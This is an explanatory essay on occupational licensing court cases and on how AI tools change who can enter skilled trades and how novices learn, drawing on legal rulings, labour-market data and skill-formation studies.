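Järlström wrote to Oregon's engineering board for help. According to *Jarlstrom v. Aldridge et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 2018), the board replied two days later that he had broken the law by calling himself an engineer. He kept publicising his findings, and in 2016 the board fined him $500 for using the title and for sending his criticism of the formula to members of the public.

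Järlström sued, and the board refunded the fine and admitted that it had violated his right to free speech. The judge, Stacie Beckerman, said the board couldn't apply the ban on unlicensed engineering to him, because he had done the analysis on his own behalf and not as a professional service. But she left the ban in place, because he hadn't shown a realistic danger that it would seriously restrict other people's free speech. He cited two other people the board had pursued, but clients had hired them for professional analysis and advice, and she thought the law could probably be applied to them. She struck down the rule that only licensed people could call themselves engineers, because it restricted a lot of legitimate speech and many ordinary jobs have "engineer" in the title.

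The Oregon board said that it would no longer pursue unregistered people for using the word "engineer" (OSBEELS, 2019). NSPE's *Federal Court Ruling Preserves Professional Engineer Designation*, from the professional engineers' society, stresses that only licensed engineers may practise engineering or call themselves professional engineers. In 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers, whose members include traffic signal designers, recommended a version of Järlström's formula.

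Oregon also exempts engineering that people do exclusively on their own property, but the exemption is narrow. Beckerman's ruling describes a homeowner who blamed the city's engineers for water damage to his house. He sent the board a letter with a statistical analysis and proposed solutions, and signed it "P.E.", for professional engineer. An Oregon appeals court held in 2013 that the exemption didn't cover him, because sending the letter to an agency took his work beyond his own property.

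### Maps for banks and maps from drones

Brent Melton, a retired banker, and his business partner sold maps to small banks through their company, Vizaline. Property deeds often describe land as a series of distances and directions from a starting point. Vizaline's software drew these as lines over a satellite photograph. It could also catch some errors in the deeds. If a deed describes a boundary that runs 100 feet east, 200 north, 100 west and 190 south, the boundary ends ten feet from where it began, so the deed must contain an error. When the software found an error like this, Vizaline told the bank to hire a surveyor.

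Mississippi's surveying board sued Vizaline in 2017, saying that it was surveying without a licence. The board wanted to shut the business down and take the money it had earned. Vizaline answered that it was only communicating information from existing deeds. A trial judge rejected that argument, ruling that rules about who may practise a profession don't raise free-speech questions.

The appeals court disagreed. In the Fifth Circuit's *Vizaline, L.L.C. v. Sarah Tracy* (2020), Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan relied on a 2018 Supreme Court decision that speech doesn't lose protection just because the speaker is a professional. He told the trial court to decide whether the licensing law, as applied to Vizaline, regulated speech, conduct, or conduct with an incidental effect on speech, but the trial court never had to. According to *Mississippi Mapping*, an account by the Institute for Justice, the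 law firm that represented Vizaline, the board agreed in December 2020 that everything the company did was legal.

Michael Jones, who had worked in welding and information technology, taught himself drone photography from the internet. He started a business photographing weddings and property, then advertised maps that builders could use to track changes in height or estimate the volume of a gravel heap. Software makes such a map by combining overlapping photographs. A single photograph distorts distances, but the software can triangulate the position of a point that appears in several, making the map accurate enough to take measurements from.

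North Carolina's board told Jones in 2019 that he was surveying without a licence. To get a licence, someone with only a high-school education needs at least seven years' experience, an apprenticeship and two exams, or nine years' experience without the apprenticeship. Jones stopped developing the mapping business and sued.

Jones lost in the Fourth Circuit's *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter* (2024). Judge James Wynn explained that a licensing rule is more likely to regulate conduct if the work has legal, economic, health or safety consequences, and more likely to regulate speech if it affects people talking in public places or expressing unpopular views. The same court had earlier ruled for unlicensed tour guides in Charleston, who talked to visitors on public streets. Jones wanted to sell measurements privately to clients who would rely on them, and the measurements didn't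 express an unpopular view.

Wynn cited a Massachusetts case in which a court ordered the owners of a condominium to remove part of it because it stood 13.2 inches over the boundary. Jones's expert witness agreed that, without the licensing law, clients would have to look out for themselves. The court held that a state could reject that approach. Wynn acknowledged that a disclaimer might have solved the problem, but said that the state didn't have to choose the least restrictive solution. Jones can still sell aerial photographs, even with rough property lines for marketing, as long as they contain no measurable data.

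The North Carolina case resembles what happens when AI brings newcomers into a trade. Jones had a tool that did much of the technical work and customers who might have paid for the result, but the licensing requirement still kept him out. Data scientists have no licence to protect them from newcomers. Under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, a state could probably require one, because sales forecasts have economic consequences and analysts usually give them to clients in private.

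The Supreme Court refused on 20 April 2026 to hear Jones's case and that of a California company that mapped property (Suderman, 2026). The refusal did not decide who was right. According to MG+M's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026), Jones asked the justices on 15 May to reconsider, and they had not decided by mid-June. The Court rarely grants such requests.

His request relied on *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), which the Supreme Court had decided three weeks before the refusal. The justices ruled 8–1 for a licensed counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on talk therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, holding that the state was regulating speech and favouring one viewpoint. Associations of surveyors and civil engineers had filed a brief in the case, which shows they thought its effects might reach beyond therapy.

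The decision doesn't abolish licences. The Court said that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, whereas Colorado had told qualified people which views they could express. It also distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. However, Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision greatly reduces the power of professions and governments to restrict what individual professionals say.

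### Legal advice from ChatGPT

The legal profession has faced do-it-yourself tools before. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed a non-lawyer to publish a book of forms for avoiding probate, because the book didn't advise any particular reader. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that filled in legal documents from users' answers to questions. Within months, the Texas legislature changed the law to permit such software if it carried a clear statement that it was no substitute for a lawyer. An AI system is harder to classify as a book because it responds to the user's facts.

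The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for practising law without a licence. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the company in January 2024, on terms that barred her from bringing it again. She later tried to reopen the case with help from ChatGPT. According to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer alleges that she then filed 21 motions and other documents, and used ChatGPT to start a new lawsuit.

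People may represent themselves in American courts, a right roughly equivalent to the owner exemption. The insurer therefore sued OpenAI, which made the tool. Its complaint, filed in Chicago in March (Nippon, 2026), accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and abusing the legal process. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

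Both sides say that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer. Nippon argues that this makes its advice illegal, while OpenAI argues that there was no practice of law, as The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) explains. In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarises OpenAI's position: people who misuse the tool to file faulty motions are responsible. At the time of the request, the court had not yet ruled on whether a chatbot can practise law.

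A bill in New York would make companies that run chatbots liable for "substantive" advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Users could sue for their losses. Telling them that they were talking to a machine would be no defence, which is the opposite of the Texas solution. The bill would exempt developers that only license their technology to someone else, so a firm that put a chatbot on its website could be liable while the model's maker was not.

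The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that chatbots should meet the same standard as people who impersonate doctors or lawyers. *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) counters that the bill covers far more than impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. Both arguments have some merit, because a chatbot that invents a licence number misleads its users, but a chatbot's explanation of how to contest an eviction may be the only help a tenant can afford.

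The bill reached the Senate floor in March 2026. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that it went to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June, and it was still there in September. If it doesn't pass by the end of the year, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Other states have started with health. Dechert, a law firm, compares the New York bill with narrower measures in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee. Since 2025, Illinois has barred AI systems from providing therapy on their own, though licensed therapists may use them for administrative work. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI systems from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. Companies may challenge rules like these on free-speech grounds, particularly after the therapy decision. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal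 judge in Florida declined to say that it did.

AI can reduce the hours an engineer spends on a set of plans, but licensing limits how far it can replace the engineer. A building department that requires a licensed engineer's seal won't accept an AI system's approval instead. The engineer who seals the plans is responsible for their contents, whatever software produced the calculations. Some other professional work, such as preparing a sales forecast for a client, doesn't require a seal.

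### Public safety and professional pay

Between a fifth and a third of American workers needed a licence in 2018, according to *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect US Consumers and Workers* (2020). In the 1950s, about one in twenty did. Supporters of licensing say customers can't judge a doctor's diagnosis or the wiring behind a wall, and that suing after a fire is a poor remedy. Opponents say licences mainly protect the people who already have them.

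The forecasting example shows why trained workers might want a licensing rule. Once AI could build the models, 300 newcomers joined the original 100 analysts, and pay fell from $50 an hour to $25. If the law had allowed only the original analysts to sell forecasts, they would have produced 200 an hour at $31.50 each and earned $63 an hour. Customers would have paid two and a half times as much per forecast as they did with the newcomers, and bought a quarter as many. The newcomers would have stayed in their $20-an-hour jobs.

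Real licences raise pay too, though probably by less. Living Economics repeats a figure of 18% from *The Economist*, but the effect of a licence is hard to separate from the effect of licence holders' skills. Practitioners often run the boards that decide what counts as their work. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the board's members were practising dentists. Such boards can now face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises them.

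The 2020 review concludes that studies have not yet found a definitive link between licensing and better service. Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home services and found that customers gave far more weight to prices and reviews than to licences. Stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers. This is strong evidence about painting, because customers can see the result, but weaker evidence about wiring, because a homeowner may give five stars to an electrician who has left a fire hazard behind the plaster.

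Rare accidents are also hard to study. If licensing cuts dangerous faults from two per thousand jobs to one, a researcher who inspects a thousand licensed jobs and a thousand unlicensed ones should expect to find one fault in the first group and two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the best evidence for licensing comes from midwifery, at a time when deaths were common enough for researchers to measure a change. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7%.

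Certification is a milder alternative, in which anyone may do the work but only people who meet a standard may use a particular title. *Life, limbs, and licensing* gives the example of car mechanics, who are generally certified rather than licensed. A certificate could help the data scientist who loses a sale because the shop owner can't tell her report from a novice's cheaper one. It wouldn't stop the novice from selling reports, and the owner would still have to decide whether the better analysis was worth three times the price.

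## How novices learn a trade when tools take the simple jobs

Apprentice electricians usually need several years of supervised work to qualify for a licence. They spend much of the first year pulling cable and fitting sockets, while junior data analysts spend theirs cleaning tables and building dashboards. Novices learn from this simple work what normal looks like, so they can later notice when something is wrong. It also gives employers a reason to pay novices who can't yet do harder work.

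Even if amateurs take only small jobs, which is the first premise of the reassuring argument, a trade that keeps all its experts today can run short of them later if novices learn on those jobs. Suppose a city has 400 trained analysts, and each year ten retire and ten juniors finish a five-year training. If employers start taking on half as many juniors, the number of trained analysts stays at 400 for five years, then falls by five a year. Twenty years after the cut, the city has 325. This is a problem only if the city still needs 400 analysts, which depends on what AI can do by then.

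### How novices pay for mentoring

Employers rarely charge novices for training because the novices' work covers the cost. Suppose a junior analyst's work is worth $50,000 a year to her employer, which pays her $35,000 and spends $15,000 of a senior analyst's time teaching her. The employer breaks even. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, hers is worth only $5,000 too, and to break even the employer would have to pay her nothing and charge her $10,000 a year. The training might still be a good investment for her, but she would have to cover the fee and her rent without a wage. A bank may refuse to lend her the money because it can't repossess a skill as it can a house.

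In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models this problem across a whole economy. Everyone spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. On each project, one expert oversees a fixed set of routine tasks, some done by machines and the rest by novices. Experts differ in skill, and a novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she works for. Novices therefore accept lower pay to work for better experts, much as junior bankers accept 100-hour weeks. But pay can't fall below zero, and the best experts, who already pay nothing, still have more applicants than places. Skill spreads because each of these experts trains more than one successor, while the weakest train nobody.

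If machines learn to do more of the routine tasks, every project produces more and needs fewer novices. Some novices who would have worked for the best experts go to weaker ones instead. Output rises immediately, but the next generation learns from worse teachers and passes on what it learned. The best experts have no financial reason to prevent this, because novices can't pay them what the training is worth.

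In Ide's numerical illustration, machines are twice as productive as novices, and the new tool cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output grows each period by a factor equal to the square root of that number, so growth falls from 30% to 10% per period. The discount rate in the illustration suggests periods of ten years, which gives these results:

| Years after the tool arrives | Output compared with no new tool |
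|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 10 | 41% higher |
| 20 | 19% higher |
| 30 | About the same |
| 40 | 16% lower |

If people value income 4% less for each year they wait for it, the early gains in this example don't make up for the later losses.

Every novice in the example has a job throughout, so the problem would not show up in employment figures. Ide therefore wants researchers to track whom juniors work for as well as how many have jobs. Some evidence suggests that this matters. Ide cites research at a large American company where younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Another study found that economists who looked for their first academic job in a bad year started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research.

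The main version of the model assumes that the economy grows only because the best experts pass on their skills, and that novices can't learn anything alone. Both assumptions make losing a good mentor more harmful in the model than it would be in practice, so the table is not a forecast.

### When automation leaves novices better off

A tool that saves enough of the expert's time can reverse Ide's result. Suppose a senior analyst runs one project with two juniors. If AI lets her run each project with one junior and half as much of her own time, she can run two projects and still train two people. If it saves enough time for a third project, she can train three. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points against such a reversal, perhaps because the tools save too little time or because experts can focus on only so much at once.

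New technology can also create new work for novices. Spreadsheets, for example, gave junior analysts data to tidy and formulas to audit. In the model, new tasks like these speed up the spread of skill because the best experts hire more novices. Some simple work, such as photocopying documents in another room, teaches juniors nothing, so they lose no training when they no longer have to do it. A junior who shares a mentor with fewer colleagues may also learn more from that mentor.

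Ide also raises the possibility that AI could do some of the teaching by showing novices many examples and answering their questions as they work. Then access to the best experts would matter less.

Novices don't always have to exchange labour for training, either. Universities charge for training, and many students can afford it because governments back their loans. Ide suggests public support for junior positions with good mentors, or for training like a hospital residency. Data analysis could adopt something similar, but someone would have to pay for the training that employers used to provide because it was profitable.

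### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for a fall in the hiring of beginners, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

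Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others, compared with 15% fewer a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, so there was no general loss of jobs.

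Employers reduced the number of young workers by hiring fewer of them. Those already in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and didn't appear where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay changed little, although Autor and Thompson's model predicts lower pay for juniors whose expert tasks AI takes over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may have cancelled out or that pay is slow to adjust.

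These results fit the first step of Ide's argument, in which firms keep their experts and need fewer novices. They don't show where the missing novices went or whom they are learning from.

### AI or the business cycle?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Another possible cause is a general slowdown in hiring. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, which hurts young people most because experienced workers already have jobs. It could hurt them more in occupations exposed to AI, because many of these require a degree. An office that hires graduates has to recruit its 22-year-olds, whereas a warehouse may already employ people it hired at 18. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21, and in occupations where few people have degrees.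 The gap also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

Education is harder to account for. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the difference to 9 points, which could more easily be due to chance. AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the larger figure is more accurate. Or something else may have hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right.

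The most exposed occupations had also been losing ground to the least exposed since the middle of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. They had gained about 13 points on that group early in the pandemic, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, but the other 17 came after November 2022 and left young workers in these occupations well below their pre-pandemic position.

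In national figures from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But the two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. Many programmers and data analysts work in these industries, so the payroll results are probably more reliable for them than for the whole economy.

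Other research is mixed. Ide reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found widespread use of chatbots in Denmark but little measurable effect on earnings, and that Johnston and Makridis found gains for younger American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have argued that the data behind those gains may not be detailed enough. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% compared with other firms, while senior employment did not fall. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

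According to *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD considers the role of language models limited. In the United States, entry-level job advertisements on Indeed were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year before, while senior ones were 14.7% higher. But American employers surveyed that spring planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates.

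AI probably explains some of the fall in junior office hiring, because a general slowdown doesn't easily account for the difference between occupations where people hand tasks to AI and those where they work alongside it. It's still unclear how much of the fall AI explains.

Junior hiring could also recover without solving the training problem. In Catrinescu's model of a firm, junior employment is lowest in 2027. Juniors' share of the staff then rises from 58% to 66% by 2035, as AI lets them do work that used to need a more expensive senior. These dates depend on how quickly Catrinescu assumes firms adopt AI. Catrinescu also assumes that people become senior only by practising on tasks AI doesn't cover, so a firm could employ many juniors and still produce few experts.

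### Doctors after using AI

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show much more about what people produce with it than about what they learn. To measure skill directly, researchers have to test people without the tool.

The best-known test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system for detecting adenomas. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. That is a drop of 60 per 1,000 examinations, though the data are consistent with a drop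 of anywhere from 16 to 105.

The study couldn't rule out a change in the patients or the season. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The doctors were also experienced, so the result is evidence that people can lose a skill, but it provides little evidence about whether novices fail to acquire one.

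A newer Norwegian trial included novices. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and reported the results in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

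| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in either group between the first and last periods. They note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

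The result for novices is less reassuring than it looks. By the last period they had about 17 months more experience than in the first, yet after the adjustment they were no better at finding polyps. Perhaps doctors learn this skill early in their training and then level off, as some earlier research suggests, or perhaps AI kept these novices from improving. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group of novices who never used AI. Three of the seven novices also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so a small loss would be easy to miss.

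### Programmers learning a new library

In an experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write complete solutions to both tasks, while the other half worked without it as a comparison group. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

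The AI users scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. They weren't clearly faster either, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI didn't. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer most needs when supervising AI-written code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

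Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
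| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But participants chose their own approach, and people who ask for explanations may learn more whatever tool they use. The groups were also tiny.

The participants had little reason to learn, because Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible. They took the quiz immediately afterwards, so the experiment didn't test whether the difference would last. Many weren't novices. More than half reported at least seven years of coding, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. In that respect the experiment complements the BCG study, where consultants who had used AI did no better than others on technical questions afterwards.

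Employers may find it hard to enforce a rule that juniors practise without AI. In an early trial of the experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% of a new group still did.

Longer-term evidence suggests that tests without AI may help people learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI use generally improved more slowly. This pattern didn't hold for users on the rosters of two elite competitions that test people without AI. These competitions may select people who use AI to practise more effectively, or the most talented programmers may learn well however they practise.

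### Apprentices on building sites

Amateurs take small jobs away from electricians, but AI can also take small tasks inside large jobs. When a homeowner installs his own ceiling fan, an apprentice has one less simple job to learn from. The apprentice can still wire the dozens of sockets in a new house while an electrician installs the panel nearby, because amateurs don't come in to do just that part of the work. An AI system can do just the data cleaning in a large analysis, so a junior analyst can lose her simple tasks even on projects that need an expert.

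AI can explain a wiring diagram but can't carry cable up a ladder, so the apprentice's labour has kept more of its value. Contractors who need help with physical work still have a reason to employ a novice, usually at a fraction of a qualified electrician's wage. Where a state requires years of supervised work for a licence, novices also have a reason to accept that wage.

The payroll data are consistent with this contrast. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by 10% in the three less exposed groups of occupations, and building work has low exposure to AI. But those groups include many other jobs, apprentices aren't counted separately, and the sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees, while many electrical contractors are that small. Demand from data-centre construction may also have helped apprentices find places.

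Novices in manual trades can still lose practice if a machine does the work they used to do. Matthew Beane, who studied how American surgeons learn, found that trainees got much less practice when hospitals used surgical robots. In open surgery, the surgeon needs someone to hold back tissue and help with stitches, but one surgeon can control a robot's instruments from a console while the trainee mostly watches. A machine that could pull cable through walls might reduce an apprentice electrician's practice in the same way.

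## When AI does the whole job without a skilled user

A drill needs someone to operate it, but an AI agent can take a manager's request for a sales dashboard, find the data, write the code, fix its own errors and deliver the result while she does something else. This is closer to hiring a cheap contractor than to buying a tool. The nail gun comparison would not reassure electricians much if homeowners could hire someone competent for two dollars an hour.

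### AI as a contractor

Some of the people who build AI want it to do whole jobs without a skilled user. OpenAI's charter, which Autor quotes, describes artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has asked how people will compete if the technology is as general as it appears. Schaal describes a 2022 paper by Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs about an economy in which machines do every task more efficiently than people. Demand for labour could then fall sharply, lowering wages. Korinek and Juelfs suggest phasing out work, starting with the least productive workers, and paying people a basic income.

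The most specific forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They brought their forecast forward after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

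The definition compares AI alone with people alone, but an employer can also have people work with the AI. A researcher can keep her job after AI outperforms her if the improvement she makes to the AI's results is worth more than she costs. She can also lose her job before then if the AI is nearly as good and far cheaper.

Suppose a freelancer would build the manager's dashboard correctly for $3,000, and an agent costs $50 per attempt and gets it right half the time. If the manager can recognise a correct dashboard, she can keep asking until she gets one, which takes two attempts on average. If she can't, she pays $50 for one attempt and has an even chance of acting on wrong figures. Hiring the freelancer then saves her money on average only if a mistake would cost more than $5,900.

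| Agent's success rate | Average cost if she can recognise a good result | If she can't, the freelancer is cheaper when a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | $5,900 |
| 80% | $63 | $14,750 |
| 95% | $53 | $59,000 |

The middle column is too favourable to the agent, because a model that misreads the data once may misread it every time. The last column is too favourable to the freelancer, who never makes a mistake in this example. Even so, an agent can take a lot of work from freelancers without matching their reliability, especially where customers can check the result or lose little if it is wrong.

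### Radar and air traffic controllers

Autor replies that tools usually amplify expertise and seldom replace it. He points out that without radar, GPS and two-way radios, air traffic controllers could do little more than watch the sky. With these tools, they earned a median of $132,250 in 2022, nearly four times as much as crossing guards, who also work to prevent collisions. He answers those who expect AI to outperform workers by comparing it to aeroplanes, which don't compete with their passengers.

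But radar only shows a controller where the aircraft are. She decides which one lands first, and her pay reflects how few people can do that safely. A system that made those decisions well would make her skill much less valuable, however useful radar had been to her. Whether AI is more like the radar or the controller depends on what it can do, which may have changed since Autor wrote in February 2024.

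He assumed then that AI was "not trustworthy with facts and numbers". That is much less true of an agent, which can write a short program to do the arithmetic, although it can still calculate the wrong thing. He also expected AI mainly to advise, coach and alert the people who make decisions, but in programming it now often does the work itself.

His third assumption was that robots would not be practical for physical work in unpredictable places for a long time. As evidence, he cited self-driving cars, which leading technology companies had failed to deliver despite huge investment. That example is now out of date. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers and mentions people's resistance to them as an obstacle to progress. The assumption itself has held up better for work inside houses.

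Two of Autor's reasons for optimism don't depend on the limits of AI. Agriculture employed about 35% of American workers in 1900 and about 1% in 2022, and the economy created other jobs for the farm workers' descendants. He also expects ageing countries to run short of workers before they run short of jobs. Both points concern the total number of jobs, and he accepts that the people whose expertise loses value probably won't be the ones whose expertise gains value.

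### The machinist's skill in a program

Machine tools show what can happen when a skill moves from a worker into a program. Machinists used to read an engineer's drawing and turn wheels and levers to cut metal to shape. According to Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity*, they chose the cutting tools and speeds, and learned much of what they knew through experience, including whom to ask when stuck.

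After the Second World War, engineers tried two ways to automate machining. General Electric's record-playback system, from 1946 and 1947, recorded a machinist's movements and repeated them. Numerical control, which prevailed, turned a mathematical description of the part into commands for the machine. EBSCO, a reference publisher, says that record-playback multiplied a machinist's value, while numerical control reduced the need for the machinist's skill.

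In *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), the historian David Noble argues that social choices decided the outcome as much as engineering did. He says that technology offers a range of possibilities, and that the military, large corporations and universities picked the one that suited them. According to notes on his essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the planners expected the software to be trivial because they didn't know how much tacit skill machinists used. The military spent $62 million on development, and the machines were still too expensive for small firms.

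Noble wrote the book as a contribution to the labour movement, and part of his story has a more ordinary explanation. The Air Force wanted helicopter rotor parts so precise that even skilled machinists had trouble making them, so a recording of a machinist would not have been enough. Kuttner and Fallows questioned the book's claims about deskilling in an exchange of letters. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, said that numerical control was mostly a tool for small workshops, where it did the opposite of deskilling. Separate departments wrote the programs in aerospace, the industry Noble studied, but Kuttner estimated that such installations made up less than 10% of the total. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, praised its history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

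The best evidence on jobs comes from Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*. They estimated each American metal industry's exposure to computerised tools from the kinds of tool it used in 1958 and how quickly manufacturers in Japan, Germany and Italy computerised each kind. Directly comparing firms that bought computerised tools with firms that didn't would be misleading, because growing firms are more likely to buy new machines. Aircraft makers were more exposed than car makers because they relied on boring and milling machines, which were computerised early. The gap in 1990 was about 10 percentage points, and the table shows what a gap of that size meant.

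| | Change with 10 points more exposure |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | 9% higher |
| Production jobs | 11% lower |
| Jobs for people with a high-school education or less | 14 to 21% lower |
| Jobs for college graduates | 19% higher |
| All jobs | 6% lower, which could be due to chance |

The technology therefore reduced production work and created work for programmers and engineers. Some of the people who lost production work went back to college, and many others moved to factories outside metalworking. Union members lost few jobs. In the most exposed areas, growth in other industries made up for the jobs lost in metalworking.

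Office workers displaced by AI may find it harder to move to other work than metalworkers did. Computerised tools took decades to spread from metal to wood and plastic, so displaced metalworkers still had a large part of manufacturing to move into. Language models became useful for writing, programming and data analysis all within a few years, so a programmer who retrains as an analyst may have to compete with them again.

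Machine tools also needed one person to write a program for each new part and another to load the metal. Much of the machinist's skill moved to the programmer, so a person was still paid for it. An agent may not need people in the same way, because it writes its own program for each job.

A technology's first decades can be a poor guide to its later effect on jobs. MIT engineers built the first numerically controlled tool in the early 1950s, but the machines remained too expensive for most factories for about twenty years. Then Japanese companies developed cheaper designs, and microprocessors cut costs further. Computerised models made up 25% of Japan's lathe exports in 1975 and 95% in 1985. A machinist in 1970 who had watched the technology disappoint people since 1952 had good reason to feel safe, but could still have ended up looking for other work before retirement.

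### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's *time horizon*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the usual version as the time people need for software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

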